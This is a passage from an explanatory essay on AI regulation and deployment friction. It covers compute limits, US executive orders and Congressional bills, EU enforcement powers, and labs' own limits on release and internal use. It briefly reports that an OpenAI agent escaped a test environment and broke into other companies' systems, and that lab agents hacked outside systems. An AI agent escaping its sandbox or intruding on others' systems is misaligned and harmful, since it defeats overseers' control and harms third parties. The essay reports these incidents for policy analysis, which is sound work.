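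To prevent explosive growth, such limits would have to hold across much of the world for decades, and enforcing them would get harder. Authorities can find the largest training runs today because those runs need so much computing power. But better methods keep reducing the amount needed for a given level of performance. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from image recognition that this amount halves every 9 to 16 months. At those rates, a developer could match a five-year-old system with between a thirteenth and a hundredth of the computing power, and the training run would fall below a fixed limit.

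Erdil and Besiroglu's historical example is Britain, which banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took workers, machines and blueprints out of the country from the 1780s until the 1840s, when Britain gave up and repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect AI regulation to look more like nuclear arms control, which is imperfect, than like the regulation of nuclear power. They think regulation is "unlikely" to block explosive growth, but uncertainty about how strictly governments will regulate is one of their main reasons for avoiding confident predictions. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

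Britain's failure to keep machines from foreigners is poor evidence on whether a country can restrict a technology at home. Arms control has also achieved a good deal. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Preventing 30% growth is also a very demanding test, and rules that failed to do so could still keep AI out of courtrooms for a generation.

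### Regulators with AI of their own

A regulator that uses AI could work faster without lowering its standards. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa. An official who had tried an early version said it took minutes to do review tasks that used to take three days. The next month, CNN reported staff complaints that Elsa invented studies. Neither account measures how quickly the agency approves drugs, and both concern models that are now old.

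Better measurements exist for a much simpler kind of review. SolarAPP+ checks applications for home solar panels against building codes and instantly issues permits to those that comply. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory found that in 2022 projects using it got through permitting and inspection about 13 working days sooner than others. SolarAPP+ is ordinary rule-checking software, and it works because the codes are precise. Chaudhri and colleagues expect AI to help turn more regulations into a form that software can check, but they warn that automating a bad rule may entrench it.

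In the earlier queueing example, an office could decide ten applications a month and received nine, and each application took one month on average. If AI doubled both numbers, the average would fall to two weeks, because a larger office copes better with random surges. But regulators who adopt AI more slowly than the companies they supervise may cause longer delays without tightening any rules.

### Expensive restrictions that lasted

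Governments sometimes keep restrictions even when they are expensive. Germany closed its last three nuclear reactors in April 2023, during an energy crisis, after postponing the date by only three and a half months. In the United States, the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost about $35 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion, and opened seven years late. Poor construction management caused much of that overrun, so safety rules account for only part of it.

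Genetically modified crops have had a similar history. As of 2025, European farmers could grow only one, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998. Scientists announced Golden Rice, which contains a source of vitamin A, in 2000. The Philippines approved it for commercial growing in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that Indians had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay in introducing the rice. Some of the delay was technical, since the first version contained too little of the nutrient.

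Housing restrictions last partly because people who own homes in an expensive city often benefit from high prices and vote in local elections, while people who would move there if it built more homes vote elsewhere.

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best example of rules loosening quickly. Pfizer and BioNTech began their final trial in late July 2020, and the FDA authorised emergency use on 11 December, after a review of about three weeks. The FDA still required a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose and a large trial, which had about 44,000 participants. Most of the time saved came from running steps in parallel, paying for factories before the results were known, and testing during a pandemic, when infections accumulated quickly.

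In 2020 everyone could see the deaths that a Covid vaccine might prevent, and there was no good substitute. When Germany closed its reactors, other power plants supplied the electricity instead. Most uses of AI in medicine and law resemble the reactors more than the vaccine, because a human professional already does the work and few people will notice what they are missing. Rules there may loosen slowly even if delay does enormous harm. A war, a pandemic or a rival's sudden lead would be more likely to produce exemptions.

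### Why a better technology may need more caution

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) shows that a more powerful technology can weaken the case for speed, rather than strengthen it as it has so far, while people are still learning how dangerous the technology is. In the paper's model, mentioned earlier, some sectors cannot switch back to the old technology if a disaster happens.

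A sector should adopt the new technology when

gain this year > (chance of disaster this year) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (long-run loss)

The long-run loss includes damages that grow as fast as the technology, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it. Damages that start at $1 a year have a present value of $1/(r − g), where r is the discount rate and g is the technology's growth rate. With a discount rate of 4%, they come to about $71 if the technology improves by 2.6% a year and $500 if it improves by 3.8%. The benefits grow too, but a delay only postpones them, while a sector that can't switch back suffers the damages permanently.

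In the main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and if it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. The disaster causes damages of one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot abandon it. If no disaster occurs, the estimated chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Under these assumptions, adoption should take about 40 years to reach every sector if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

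Those numbers are illustrations, and the longer one depends heavily on a growth rate just below the discount rate. The result reverses in sectors where the possible damages are smaller than the benefits, so a faster-improving technology should spread faster there. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger by waiting. If people learn mostly from use, as with the pilots in Utah, some early adoption is worth the risk. The model also has a single decision-maker, so it cannot represent a country that fears a rival will go first.

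The model does give good reason not to treat all AI alike. In the model, private firms adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sector-specific taxes would correct this, but setting them requires a lot of information. A simpler policy lets low-damage sectors choose freely whether to adopt AI and bars the rest until the technology has a safer record. This would suit a scan reader or a hiring tool, whose dangers depend on where people use it. It works less well for an AI model that could help someone attack a power grid, since the attacker might buy access as an ordinary customer in a low-damage sector.

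### Rules on a use and rules on a model

California's freeway ban is a rule on how AI is used. It applies to Waymo because Waymo's cars carry people at high speed, and it doesn't apply to a chatbot, however capable. A rule on a model applies because the model is highly capable, whatever its customers plan to do with it.

Several rules on how AI is used have recently loosened, including Utah's on prescriptions, and the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems. The exceptions, such as the freeway ban, mostly followed a visible failure or involved vulnerable people. Rules on the strongest models are tightening, though they started from almost nothing.

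In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced ("frontier") models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The reviews are voluntary, and the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The White House finalised a testing framework in August but had not published it by September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Later that month it announced a second order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

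Six companies signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. These promises are also voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

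### Three proposals in Congress

Congress has moved more slowly. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call reported that agreement was hard to reach and that Trump still opposed regulation (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

The proposals themselves have become much stronger. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three main ones as they stood on 4 December:

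| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Rep. Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
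| Stage | Bill | Bill | Discussion draft |

None of the three is law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force. The last provision is a big change from the original FRONTIER Act of July 2026, which would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored that version, has not formally joined the new one, so the stronger text may have lost the bill support.

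Accidents at the labs probably contributed to the tougher proposals, but they can't explain the first ones. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models on 21 July, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI admitted that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems.

Hashim and colleagues regard SAFE as the strongest of the three but criticise its timing. The commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would begin only after 18 months. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow in that period from 27 hours to about five months of full-time work. Officials would then have to test systems very different from the ones they had written standards for.

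They would also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on another proposed framework, under which a federal testing centre would have to evaluate each frontier model but could not block it. If the centre missed its deadline, the company could release the model, so the rule would guarantee testing before release only when the centre could keep up. The institute adds that with roughly five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch.

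Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, the voluntary reviews are stricter in practice than on paper, perhaps because few companies want to refuse a government that can make trouble for them in other ways. A president can start or drop such pressure quickly.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). In December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month because their agents had hacked outside systems.

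### Limits that the labs propose or impose

Some labs are asking for limits. Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that governments should be able to block risky training and place evaluators inside labs. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it regulates.

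There is some reason to be suspicious of Amodei's November plan, because companies' general statements are a poor guide to the legal text they will support. A month earlier, Politico had published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers, which did not go as far as the plan. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

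OpenAI requires a model to pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited internet access.

A limit on strong models also needs a way to measure strength. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that OpenAI's leaders have suggested using how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If he is right, a lab could stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

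Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This is a new kind of deployment friction, in which customers may wait for a better model because its developer distrusts it, even though it could do the work.

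### Public release and use inside the lab

Suppose a lab builds a much stronger model every six months, and a regulator takes six months to approve each one for release. The public is always one model behind, but the lab can use its newest model for research immediately, so its progress may not slow. A release rule therefore delays most of the economic benefits of AI without necessarily delaying the development of superintelligence.

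Amodei's proposed wait applies inside the lab. If it added 90 days to six months of work on each model, each model would take nine months and progress would run at two-thirds of its former speed. If AI later shortened the work to one month, each model would take four months with the same wait, and progress would run at a quarter of its speed without the wait. A fixed wait becomes more restrictive as AI gets better at research, so the pressure to abandon it would be greatest when the next model was likely to be most dangerous.

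Foreign rivals add to that pressure. A lab with an eight-month lead could wait 90 days once and stay ahead, but three such waits would use up the lead unless its rivals also waited or depended on copying its work. A release rule is easier to keep, because a government can apply it to every company that sells in its market, including foreign ones. It can't control research in another country this way. Models that anyone can download are harder to control under either kind of rule.

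Pre-release reviews that take a few weeks could therefore stay in place for years, even in a race. Limits on research inside labs seem unlikely to last long if only one country imposes them, unless its labs have a comfortable lead or an accident frightens its rivals too. Compliance with an international agreement would be easier to check now, while only a few companies with enormous data centres can build the strongest models. By Erdil and Besiroglu's reasoning, checking will get harder as building such models takes less computing power.

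Limits on internal use are also harder to enforce at home. Anyone can see when a company releases a model, but outsiders can't easily tell which models its researchers are using. Under SAFE, government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. In Europe, some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts the labs' testing outside the AI Act, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If a government blocked releases but ignored internal use, the most capable systems could keep running inside companies, where it would have the most difficulty monitoring them.
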